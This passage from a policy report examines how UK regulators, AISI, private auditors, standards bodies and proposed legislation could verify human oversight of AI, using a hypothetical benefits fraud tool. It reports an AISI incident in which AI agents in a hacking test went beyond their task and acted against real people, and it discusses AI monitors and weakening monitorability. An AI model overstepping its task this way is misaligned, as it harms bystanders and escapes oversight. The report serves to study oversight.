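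Firms recognise part of the problem. Wraight reports that 54% found it difficult to apply their usual rules for managing model risk to models from vendors, and DIGIT reports that 34% cited limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside AI. The regulators warned against comparing these figures directly with earlier surveys, because the respondents and questions had changed, but poor understanding is not new. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that nearly half of the firms using AI in 2024 had only a "partial understanding" of it.

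As well as using surveys, the FCA gathers evidence by supervising firms and through AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI with the regulator's support. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, draws on both. Joining AI Live Testing is voluntary, so a bank that suspects its fraud tool has a hidden bypass is unlikely to take part.

The Treasury has also started to use its power to bring suppliers under direct supervision. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained in April 2026 that these powers were "sitting unused". The committee had also accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response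 to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Treasury has since designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and the regulators were due to begin overseeing them on 13 July.

This oversight covers only resilience, as Wraight notes, so the regulators have gained no new power over the much smaller company that wrote the fraud tool's timer.

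### What AISI can do

Breeze told the committee that working with AISI was very helpful to Ofcom because Ofcom has no powers over developers. AISI has the technical skills that most regulators lack. The government created AISI's predecessor, a taskforce, in 2023 with an initial £100 million, nearly six times the EHRC's frozen annual budget. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes AISI's work as testing the most advanced AI models for their capabilities and the risk of misuse. Its staff build tasks for AI agents, run them in controlled environments and study the records, often before the developer releases the model.

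The work is difficult even for specialists. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident the institute reported in August. During a hacking test, AISI gave AI agents access to the internet, as a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

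AISI disclosed the failure itself and explained what it had changed, which is a good reason to trust its account of its own work. The incident also shows that technical expertise doesn't guarantee good human oversight. AISI's staff understood the agents far better than a caseworker could be expected to understand a fraud score, but the agents still acted against real people before anyone stopped them.

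AISI cannot compel any company to give it access. Developers have generally cooperated, partly because its tests can find dangerous flaws before criminals do, and partly because cooperating helps their reputation. A company that sells a benefits tool has weaker reasons to take part, because its product is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon and a bad result could drive customers away.

### The 17-day interruption in autumn 2026

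On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". US officials wanted to examine the models first. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that the officials wanted to be sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners.

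Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that cites Politico, says the companies did not object and that Anthropic then limited AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, so US developers could again give AISI early access.

The 17 days are the time between two newspaper reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI's own pause on its highest-risk cyber tests was still in force for the first few of the 17 days.

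Even an interruption of a little over two weeks can be serious, because the value of a test before release depends on timing. If a developer launches a model during the interruption, AISI can test it only afterwards, when companies may already have built it into their products. The episode also showed that AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the developers' goodwill.

Several proposals would create a legal right of access, which would have changed the companies' position but not removed the conflict. A US developer facing a British order to provide a model and a White House request to withhold it would have had to choose between them or delay its British launch. A UK court can enforce an order much more easily against a vendor with its staff, servers and customers in the UK than against a model developer in California.

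If the fraud tool's vendor used an American language model to summarise claimants' files, the ICO could still examine the benefits office's settings and logs under its own powers. But it would probably ask AISI for an opinion on how the model behaves, and in early October AISI might not have been able to give one for the newest models.

### Monitoring a model and reviewing its output

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly use a second AI model as the monitor. This second model reads the first model's actions and often its chain of thought (the text in which the first model works through a problem), and it can block an action or refer it to a person.

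AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, based on AISI's tests of advanced models before their release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

In these tests, AISI examines whether a monitor can detect what a model is doing. An auditor of the fraud tool would instead examine whether the benefits office's caseworkers recognise a wrong flag and can stop the payment from being cut off. A simple scoring tool could be very easy to monitor, with every calculation on record, even if caseworkers approved 300 of its flags in five minutes.

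The two questions overlap when a product uses an AI monitor to decide what a person sees. Suppose a vendor replaced the fraud tool with an agent that gathered records and drafted decisions, and a monitor sent only the drafts it flagged as suspicious to a caseworker. If the monitor caught 90% of the wrong drafts and the caseworker rejected 60% of the wrong ones she received, together they would stop 54% of all wrong drafts. The vendor could truthfully say that a caseworker reviewed every suspicious draft, although nearly half of the wrong ones would get through. If the model became harder to monitor and the monitor caught only 60%, together they would stop 36%, even though the caseworker was working as well as before.

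AISI has published a good deal about how models behave, but there is no clear public evidence that it has ever measured how many errors a commercial product's human reviewers catch. It could probably learn to do so faster than most regulators, since its staff already design tests that contain known wrong behaviour. It would need specialists in benefits law, a benefits office willing to lend caseworkers for a few weeks, and a vendor willing to give it access to the product, and either the office or the vendor could refuse.

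## Private auditors, accreditation and evaluators inside companies

Private firms could check the fraud tool instead, since regulators are short of staff and AISI cannot compel anyone. Successive ministers have encouraged a market in AI assurance, the business of testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. Some developers of the most advanced models have also started letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

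### The government's assurance roadmap

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market. They employ about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. DSIT expects that to grow almost nineteenfold, to £18.8 billion by 2035, if barriers to AI adoption fall, but the forecast is too uncertain to rely on heavily. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeats the £18.8 billion figure and also quotes a trade body director who expects the market to grow sixfold.

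DSIT found that the quality of the firms' services was unclear, and cited research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Firms that assess other companies' systems make up a fairly small part of the market.

To raise standards, DSIT considered certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to start with individuals, probably auditors first, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field.

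Certifying methods would arguably do more to help check an oversight claim. Firms using a certified planted-error test would have to choose errors and report margins in the same way, so a benefits office could compare their results. DSIT objected mostly on practical grounds. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off. Experts are also still working out how best to test AI, so a certificate could suggest agreement that doesn't exist. DSIT thought accreditation wouldn't achieve much yet because the firms were too varied and there were too few standards.

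All of these options concern the auditor. DSIT left certification of AI products out of scope, so even if the plan fully succeeds, nobody will certify that the fraud tool cannot bypass the caseworker.

DSIT also wants to map the information that auditors need, because companies often withhold it. Its starting list covers the limits of a system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, arrangements for oversight and later changes, and governance documents. An auditor could use the entry on oversight and changes to ask when the vendor added the ten-day timer. The list doesn't mention each customer's settings, the caseworker's screen or the logs of who confirmed each flag, although a more detailed version might. The list will feed into best practice guidelines, but DSIT has promised only to explore ways of putting those into effect, so a vendor could still refuse to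 share the information.

### What the government has delivered since

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium is to do most of this work. It launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. Other members include the accreditation service UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The consortium has an initial term of one year, and the Prime Minister broke up DSIT in the second month of that term.

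BCS's *AI assurance* lists what the consortium should produce by the end of that year, including a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a way to register practitioners, and requirements on access to information. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the work as under way, but the sector still had no agreed skills framework or professional body to uphold standards.

DSIT announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund and planned to invite applications in spring 2026, but the fund's progress is harder to follow. In July, OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the money as yet to be issued, and techUK planned a late-September discussion of what the fund should prioritise as it opened.

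DSIT's contract notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records a direct award of £10.5 million before VAT to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is responsible for the UK's measurement standards. The contract runs to March 2030. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund. If the contract comes out of the fund's £11 million, about £500,000 remains for other recipients.

The centre could still be useful to an auditor of human oversight. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, an announcement of an event on 10 November, says the centre will work on defining what a test measures and on quantifying uncertainty, both of which planted-error tests need. But the contract particularly emphasises highly capable AI, so a simple fraud score may not be a high priority.

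### Accreditation and the available standards

UKAS assesses certification bodies, which audit vendors and issue certificates. It does not inspect AI products. A vendor's certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* sets out the international standards for certification. A vendor seeking a certificate must meet ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its work on AI, including leadership, risk management, monitoring and improvement. The certification body must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard on competence and impartiality, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI.

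This system is now operating. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it had received UKAS's first such accreditation. Six other certifiers were at an earlier stage of the pilot, and UKAS reported that 12 more had applied. In August 2026 PECB (2026), a company that certifies individual professionals, gained UKAS accreditation for its certificate for lead auditors of AI management systems. A year earlier, DSIT had found no certificate of competence in AI assurance from any UKAS-accredited body.

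Standards on human oversight are less advanced. ISO (2024) has published the specification on controllability that DSIT's 2024 guidance described as in development. In November, ISO (2025) circulated a draft of broader guidance on human oversight. The following August, ISO (2026) issued a draft on how to design schemes that assess AI systems themselves.

The closest match to the fraud tool's claim is a draft European standard, EN 18229-3. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the UK version to 30 July. According to BSI's page for public comments, which has the same title, the standard is mainly for vendors, meaning organisations that put AI systems on the market.

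DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has sections on testing for automation bias, on overloaded reviewers, on the time available to react, and on functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Another section covers technical ways to block unreviewed outputs from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. A benefits office would want the same block to stop a timer from releasing decisions that nobody has reviewed.

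| Standard | What it covers | Status | Use in an audit of the fraud tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Published in 2023 | Shows whether the vendor assesses and records risks |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Bodies that certify management systems | Published in 2015 and 2025 | Helps a buyer judge the certifier |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Published in 2024 | Helps to test whether a rejection or stop command takes effect |
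| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft in November 2025 | Could supply shared terms and good practice |
| EN 18229-3 | Human oversight of AI systems | Draft in July 2026 | Could supply requirements for the product and for tests of automation bias |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | Schemes for assessing AI systems | Draft in August 2026 | Could help someone design a product certificate |

European standards bodies are writing EN 18229-3 to support the EU's AI Act, so UK law doesn't require a vendor to follow it. A UK buyer could require it in the contract, and vendors that also sell in the EU may adopt it anyway. The contract could also set a minimum detection rate, which UK law doesn't set.

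### Why certifying a management system does not verify a product

Suppose the fraud tool's vendor requires a manager to assess the risks of every new feature. The manager writes that the timer could confirm flags nobody has read, accepts the risk because customers can switch the timer off, and signs the form. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who checks that form finds that the vendor followed its procedure, so the vendor can keep its certificate even though the sentence in its brochure is false.

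The auditor might never see the form, because certification audits rely on samples. The certificate may also cover only part of the company. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from AIQI, an international group that promotes standards and accreditation for AI, calls the standard's concept of an organisation quite flexible. A vendor might certify its development team and leave out the support engineers who change customers' settings.

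The French medical device company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while it held a European certificate for its quality system. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008 and never inspected the implants or PIP's business records during that period, so the certificate was not proof of what the implants contained. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

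A certificate still has some value to a later auditor, because a vendor that records each change and who approved it leaves evidence the auditor can check. Many AI developers keep less complete records.

### Making assurance a profession

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked 15 practitioners and experts what it would take to make AI assurance a profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, ran the study jointly. Interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about an AI system's performance and risks, and a claim about human oversight fits that description well.

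They also agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. An audit of the fraud tool would also need expertise in experimental psychology and benefits, which is not on that list. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks for different specialisms, which could cover these two fields.

Interviewees disagreed about who should certify practitioners. Some also thought standards limit what an assessment covers and can achieve. For example, an auditor hired to check a vendor against ISO/IEC 42001 has little reason to spend a day watching caseworkers. The fifteen interviews can't show how common each view is.

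Participants expected regulation and market pressure to drive the profession's growth. Since UK law doesn't require anyone to audit the fraud tool's claim, the pressure would have to come from buyers, and Groves and colleagues suggest using public procurement to create it. They also recommend showing clients how assurance serves their business priorities. That may persuade a vendor to pay for an audit, but if the vendor's priority is sales, a report that caseworkers catch 20% of wrong flags wouldn't help it.

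The study's glossary also gives reason to question the word "third-party" in DSIT's title. Groves and colleagues call an audit second-party when the auditor has a contract with the company it examines, and third-party when there is no contract, though they admit the line can blur. On that definition, a firm that the vendor hires is a second party.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho argued for audits by genuine outsiders in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). They compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. A hired auditor usually answers the questions in the contract, whereas an outsider can choose what to audit and what to ask on behalf of the people a system affects. For example, a welfare rights group could collect letters from claimants and look for cases where payments stopped before any caseworker wrote to the claimant.

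But the group couldn't read the fraud tool's code, and the vendor might threaten to sue. Raji and colleagues therefore want outsiders to have access and legal protection, with accreditation and an oversight board to maintain standards. They doubt that audits will make companies accountable without institutions designed to support them. In the UK, only Parliament could give such outsiders a right to enter a vendor's premises.

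### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The deepest access any private evaluator has publicly described is inside AI developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports but has no veto. Other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

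OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It agreed scopes of work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's terms at Anthropic seem better suited to following unexpected leads, because an evaluator who can look around like an employee doesn't need to know in advance which documents to request. OpenAI's approach brings in four teams, who may disagree with one another publicly, but all four could miss a problem that falls between their agreed scopes. Both companies' power to remove confidential information could also be broad, because most of what happens inside an AI company is confidential, so how much each company removes will matter more than how the terms are worded.

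Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large American banks. The two have similar daily access, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR also works at OpenAI, so it depends on the goodwill of two competing companies. It acknowledged this kind of pressure in its Hugging Face report.

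These evaluators could examine a serious oversight claim, such as whether a developer's staff would notice a misbehaving AI agent and stop it in time. They have no obvious reason to study oversight in a benefits office, even one whose fraud tool runs on the developer's model.

### Payment, choice of auditor and scope

The main objection to private auditing is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope of the audit. An auditor who hopes for another contract may give the client the benefit of the doubt without lying. A vendor can also get a clean report from a strict auditor by limiting the audit to parts of the product that work.

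ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for certifiers, classes payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the conflict-of-interest rules in ISO/IEC 42006. They treat selling data protection or risk management services to a certification client as a conflict, but allow certifiers to teach public courses that contain only generic information. These rules stop a certifier from auditing its own advice, but the client can still choose a more lenient certifier next time.

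Defenders of private auditing point out that companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors rely on the results. But financial audits have a good deal of legal support. UK auditors have a right to see a company's books, and anyone at the company who knowingly misleads them commits an offence. Listed companies, banks and insurers must put the audit out to tender at least every ten years and change firms after 20. A regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, can fine auditors for bad work.

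Even this doesn't always work. KPMG had audited the construction company Carillion for 19 years when Carillion collapsed in 2018, and the regulator didn't fine KPMG until 2023, when it imposed a £21 million penalty. But an AI auditor who missed the fraud tool's timer would face no comparable regulator.

Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for audits of frontier AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and would observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and working for those companies. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the client.

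Good experimental evidence supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher.

For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories later polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things together, the result doesn't show which change mattered most. For the fraud tool, a second team could repeat the measurement by planting a fresh batch of errors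 at the same office.

Assigned auditors still need enough time and staff. Public Sector Audit Appointments, a national body, chose the auditors for most English councils and other local bodies for the 2022/23 accounts, but the auditors finished only five of 467 audits by the September 2023 deadline. AI assurance has far fewer experienced auditors than accountancy, and a scheme that assigned them to every high-risk product could soon have a similar backlog.

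### Whether a UK regulator could rely on private reports

A regulator can use a private report as a lead. If an embedded evaluator or a certifier described a hidden timer, the ICO could send the benefits office an assessment notice the same week. It would be much riskier for the ICO to use the report in place of its own audit, because it would need to know who chose the questions, what the company removed and what happens to an auditor who gets it wrong.

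Banking offers a model for how auditors could work with regulators. A bank's financial auditor has a legal duty to tell regulators about certain serious problems, even if the bank objects. An AI auditor who discovers that a vendor's brochure is false has no such duty. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one, which would at least let officials judge the redactions. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, for example if the vendor adds a timer after the audit.

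The table checks each arrangement against the five conditions for an independent audit. The last row covers the case where a regulator orders the report under its existing powers.

| Arrangement | Legal power over the vendor | Technical access | Expertise | Standard | Independence and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered auditor whom the vendor hires | None | Whatever the contract allows | Skills framework in preparation | Agreed with the client | Vendor chooses and pays, and can restrict publication by contract |
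| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | None; certification is voluntary | Mainly records, interviews and samples | Strong on management systems | Clear, but about the organisation | UKAS supervises the certifier; vendor chooses and pays |
| METR at Anthropic | None | Close to an employee's | Strong on advanced models | No agreed test of human reviewers | No veto, but narrow redactions and access by invitation |
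| Four assessors at OpenAI | None | Within each agreed scope | Strong on advanced models | No agreed test of human reviewers | Own reports, with redactions and requests for delay |
| Outside expert reporting to a regulator | As far as the regulator's statute goes | As far as the order and statute allow | Regulator can reject a weak candidate | Regulator can specify a test | Regulator sets the subject; audited firm usually pays |

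Private auditors could be most useful to a regulator in that last role. The ICO could announce in advance that anyone who writes a report for it needs experience of testing human reviewers, and could pay a second firm to repeat part of the planted-error test. Neither measure would cover a vendor that only supplies the software.

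## Proposals for a new statutory regulator

The ICO cannot audit a company that sells the fraud tool as software and never handles claimants' data unless Parliament gives it the power to do so. Two parliamentary committees called for new legislation in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a regulator covering all kinds of AI, while the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on the most capable models.

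### Prior approval by a single AI regulator

UK regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of its September report. This is true of the fraud tool but too sweeping for reactors and many medical devices, which are already examined before use.

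The committee wants an AI Bill that sorts systems by risk. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that low-risk uses would include shopping, planning social events and simple administrative tasks. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. The Bill would ban the development of very powerful AI that could evade human control, as well as some uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions.

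The fraud tool should count as high-risk, because a wrongly stopped payment can leave a family unable to pay the rent. But its vendor would have a reason to argue for a lower rating. It could say that the tool only sorts files for caseworkers, which sounds like a simple administrative task, and that the software decides nothing because a caseworker reviews its flags. If the regulator agreed, it would exempt the tool from the procedure that could have tested the vendor's claim about oversight. To avoid this, the regulator could first rate the tool as if nobody reviewed its flags, then lower the rating only if the vendor or the office produced evidence that caseworkers catch errors.

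Requiring approval both to provide and to deploy a system would suit this case, because the vendor and the benefits office share control. An assessor could search the workflow code for the timer and check that a rejection clears a flag before the vendor could sell the tool. Before the office could switch it on, an assessor could look at the settings, the caseloads and the connection to the payment system, then plant errors during a trial period.

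The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants everyone in the supply chain to carry out due diligence, in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. The vendor's duty would no longer depend on whether it handles personal data, so the vendor would be accountable for a timer it wrote even if a customer switched the timer on. Due diligence can turn into paperwork, as a management certificate can, so the duty would be most useful if the regulator could also test the product.

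The committee says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement, and it wants stronger data protection rules on automated decisions. The experiments support the committee's view of mere presence, but that view excludes only the weakest arrangements. An assessor would still need a standard for how much human involvement is enough.

A code of practice could set a standard, since Rijo reports that the committee prefers broad principles in the Act and detail in codes. The code might limit the errors that get past both the tool and the caseworker, rather than set one detection rate for every product. If a tool is wrong in 10% of its flags and caseworkers catch 80% of those errors, 2% of flags lead to a wrong result. The result is also 2% if the tool is wrong in 3% of its flags and caseworkers catch only a third of those errors. This limit would let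 a vendor improve the software or the review, whichever is easier, but the vendor would have to measure both.

Approval would need a lot of staff. If a full audit takes five people six weeks and each assessor works 44 weeks a year, 100 assessors, roughly the number of technical specialists at AISI, could complete about 147 audits a year. If 1,000 products needed approval, the last vendor in the queue would wait nearly seven years. The regulator could give simpler products a lighter check, or use private assessors as the medical device system does. If it uses private assessors, it should assign them itself, because the Gujarat experiment suggests that assessors chosen and paid by the companies they audit tend to report favourable results.

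The committee wants the new body to be independent and statutory. Its independence needs particular care when the government is the vendor's customer. A regulator funded by the Cabinet Office, which promotes AI in public services, would find it awkward to report that a flagship benefits tool didn't work. The National Audit Office avoids this problem by answering to Parliament instead of ministers.

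The report contains no draft clauses, so a lot would depend on how ministers wrote the legislation. The committee's summary mentions codes of practice, transparency requirements and sanctions. For the fraud tool, a power to run test cases through the live product would be more useful than any of these. The CMA has a similar power over the largest technology firms.

### New powers over the most advanced models

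The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made recommendations on all ten of the gaps it found. These include a lack of model access, independent verification, safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reporting, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

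AISI is poorly suited to hold a power to halt releases. The committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation AISI depends on, and developers might share less with testers who could ban their products. A separate regulator could make the decision on AISI's technical advice. Aviation has a similar division, in which one body investigates accidents and the CAA regulates the industry. Separation would reduce the problem but not remove it, because developers would still know that AISI's results might reach the regulator.

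These powers would not cover the fraud tool, because the committee distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes, and the fraud tool has only one. If the tool used a frontier model to summarise claimants' files, the regulator could demand evidence about the model from the company that developed it. Its powers would still not cover the vendor's prompt, the caseworker's screen or the timer, so a model could pass every safety test and be used in a product that stops payments before anyone has looked at them.

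Two of the committee's broader ideas might reach further. One is a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. If the law defined "developer" to include a company that builds a product on someone else's model, the duty would resemble the one health and safety law already places on designers of work equipment. The other is a framework of digital rights with remedies, which could help a claimant challenge a stopped payment but would normally apply after the harm.

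Better protection for whistleblowers, which would address the tenth gap, would be easy to extend to ordinary products. The engineer who wrote the timer knows where it is, and a message from her could save an auditor weeks of searching.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed a more direct route to an audit in a private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament closed for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed in 2026 because the parliamentary session ended before both Houses had passed it.

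The bill would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and accredit independent AI auditors. It would also have required ministers to make regulations under which any business that develops, deploys or uses AI must let accredited auditors examine its "processes and systems". That wording would clearly have covered the fraud tool's vendor, whether or not it handled personal data. Access to systems could also have let auditors examine the code as well as the policy documents. It is less clear whether a government benefits office would have counted as a business.

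The bill left the harder questions to the regulations, such as how often an audit would take place, who would choose and pay the auditor, what share of errors a reviewer should catch, and whether the public would see the result. The duty was also very broad. It would have applied equally to a café that used a chatbot to plan staff rotas and the company behind a fraud tool, at least until ministers wrote exemptions.

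### The EU's duty to design for human oversight

The EU's AI Act already contains the sort of rule that UK law lacks. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

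High-risk uses include recruitment, the management of workers, and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim essential benefits. The fraud tool would probably count as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, and the vendor might describe its product this way. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which closes much of the loophole that a British risk-based law could leave open.

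Article 14 is weaker on results, because a vendor must enable caseworkers to stay aware of automation bias, and a warning on the screen might do that without helping them catch more errors. The Act also doesn't require a person to approve every output of a benefits tool, so a vendor could comply even if the brochure's sentence was false.

For most of these uses, the vendor assesses its own compliance. It compares its design, documents and quality system with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the product in an EU database. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. No independent body has to check the human oversight in a hiring or benefits tool before the vendor starts selling it.

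National authorities can investigate afterwards by demanding documents and data, and can obtain the source code if it is necessary and other methods have proved insufficient. An authority that suspected the fraud tool had a hidden timer could therefore go further than the ICO could with a software-only vendor in the UK. How well authorities do this will depend on each country's staff and budget, as it would in Britain.

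These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed new dates in May 2026. The duties would apply to uses such as hiring and benefits from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. So there is no record yet of how well authorities check the design duty.

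Rijo quotes the Joint Committee on Human Rights' view that the EU AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for due diligence duties. The committee would go well beyond the Act on approval, because a British vendor of a high-risk benefits tool would need outside approval, whereas an EU vendor signs its own declaration.

### The case for strengthening existing regulators

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes evidence from February 2026 in which Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, defended the present system. He argued that the law should deal with specific harms, and that a company's liability is the same whether it uses AI or an older statistical method. Most regulators check compliance after release, as they do for other technologies, while AISI studies the most advanced models beforehand.

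He said the government acts when it finds a gap. It had found that the Online Safety Act might not cover some AI chatbots, so it asked Parliament for a power to include them. It had also set up a fund to build regulators' AI skills, and Ofcom had hired many more machine learning engineers. The ICO's evidence earlier that month partly supported him, because William Malcolm told the committee that the ICO's powers were sufficient.

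The minister was less convincing about products like the fraud tool. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system with serious risks in its design, he cited the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places on automated decisions. Those conditions bind the deployer, and nobody has to check that they are met before the system goes live. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked whether the government had finished an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. The minister had not seen an analysis covering AI as a whole, and couldn't say whether regulators outside his department had done their own.

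Onwurah then asked who was responsible for ethical standards when government uses AI to analyse benefits. He answered that the Department for Work and Pensions has its own requirements and that the Government Digital Service shares standards across departments. When she asked what powers the service had to enforce them, he offered to write to her because the subject was outside his portfolio. Even if a department's internal standards are good, a claimant whose payment it has stopped would have to trust it to follow them.

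The best argument for using existing regulators instead of creating a new one is that Parliament could close the fraud tool's main gap with a short amendment. It could extend the ICO's audit power to companies that supply software for significant decisions about people, and let the ICO run test cases on that software. Ministers could use their existing power to define meaningful human involvement to require evidence that reviewers catch errors. Together these changes would provide legal power, technical access and a standard, probably years sooner than a new organisation could. The ICO would still need money for auditors, and a product could still fall outside these rules if its outputs did not count as decisions under data protection law, as with the "kill questions" in recruitment.

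The table tests each option against the five conditions, with the fraud tool as the example.

| Option | Legal power over the vendor | Technical access | Expertise | Standard | Independence and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Human Rights' regulator | Yes, if the tool counts as high-risk | Depends on the drafting | Needs a large new staff | Codes could limit uncaught errors | Independent by statute; publication depends on the drafting |
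| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's frontier powers | No, only over the developer of an underlying frontier model | To the model, not the finished tool | AISI could advise on models | Risk thresholds for models, not for caseworkers | AISI's need for cooperation favours a separate regulator |
| Lord Holmes's bill | Yes | To processes and systems | Accredited auditors, once they exist | Left open | Authority accredits auditors; choice and payment left open |
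| Amended ICO powers | Yes, after an amendment | Existing audit powers plus test cases | Needs more auditors | Ministers could set one by regulation | Independent; now publishes only summaries |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the vendor sells in the EU, once the duties apply | Documents and data; source code as a last resort | Varies by country | Duty on design, with no detection rate | Vendor assesses itself before sale; authorities can check later |

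### Growth and duplication

Critics of a new regulator worry that British companies and public services would get AI later than their competitors. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. She argues that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and needs quick access to American and Chinese models, partly to find security flaws before attackers do.

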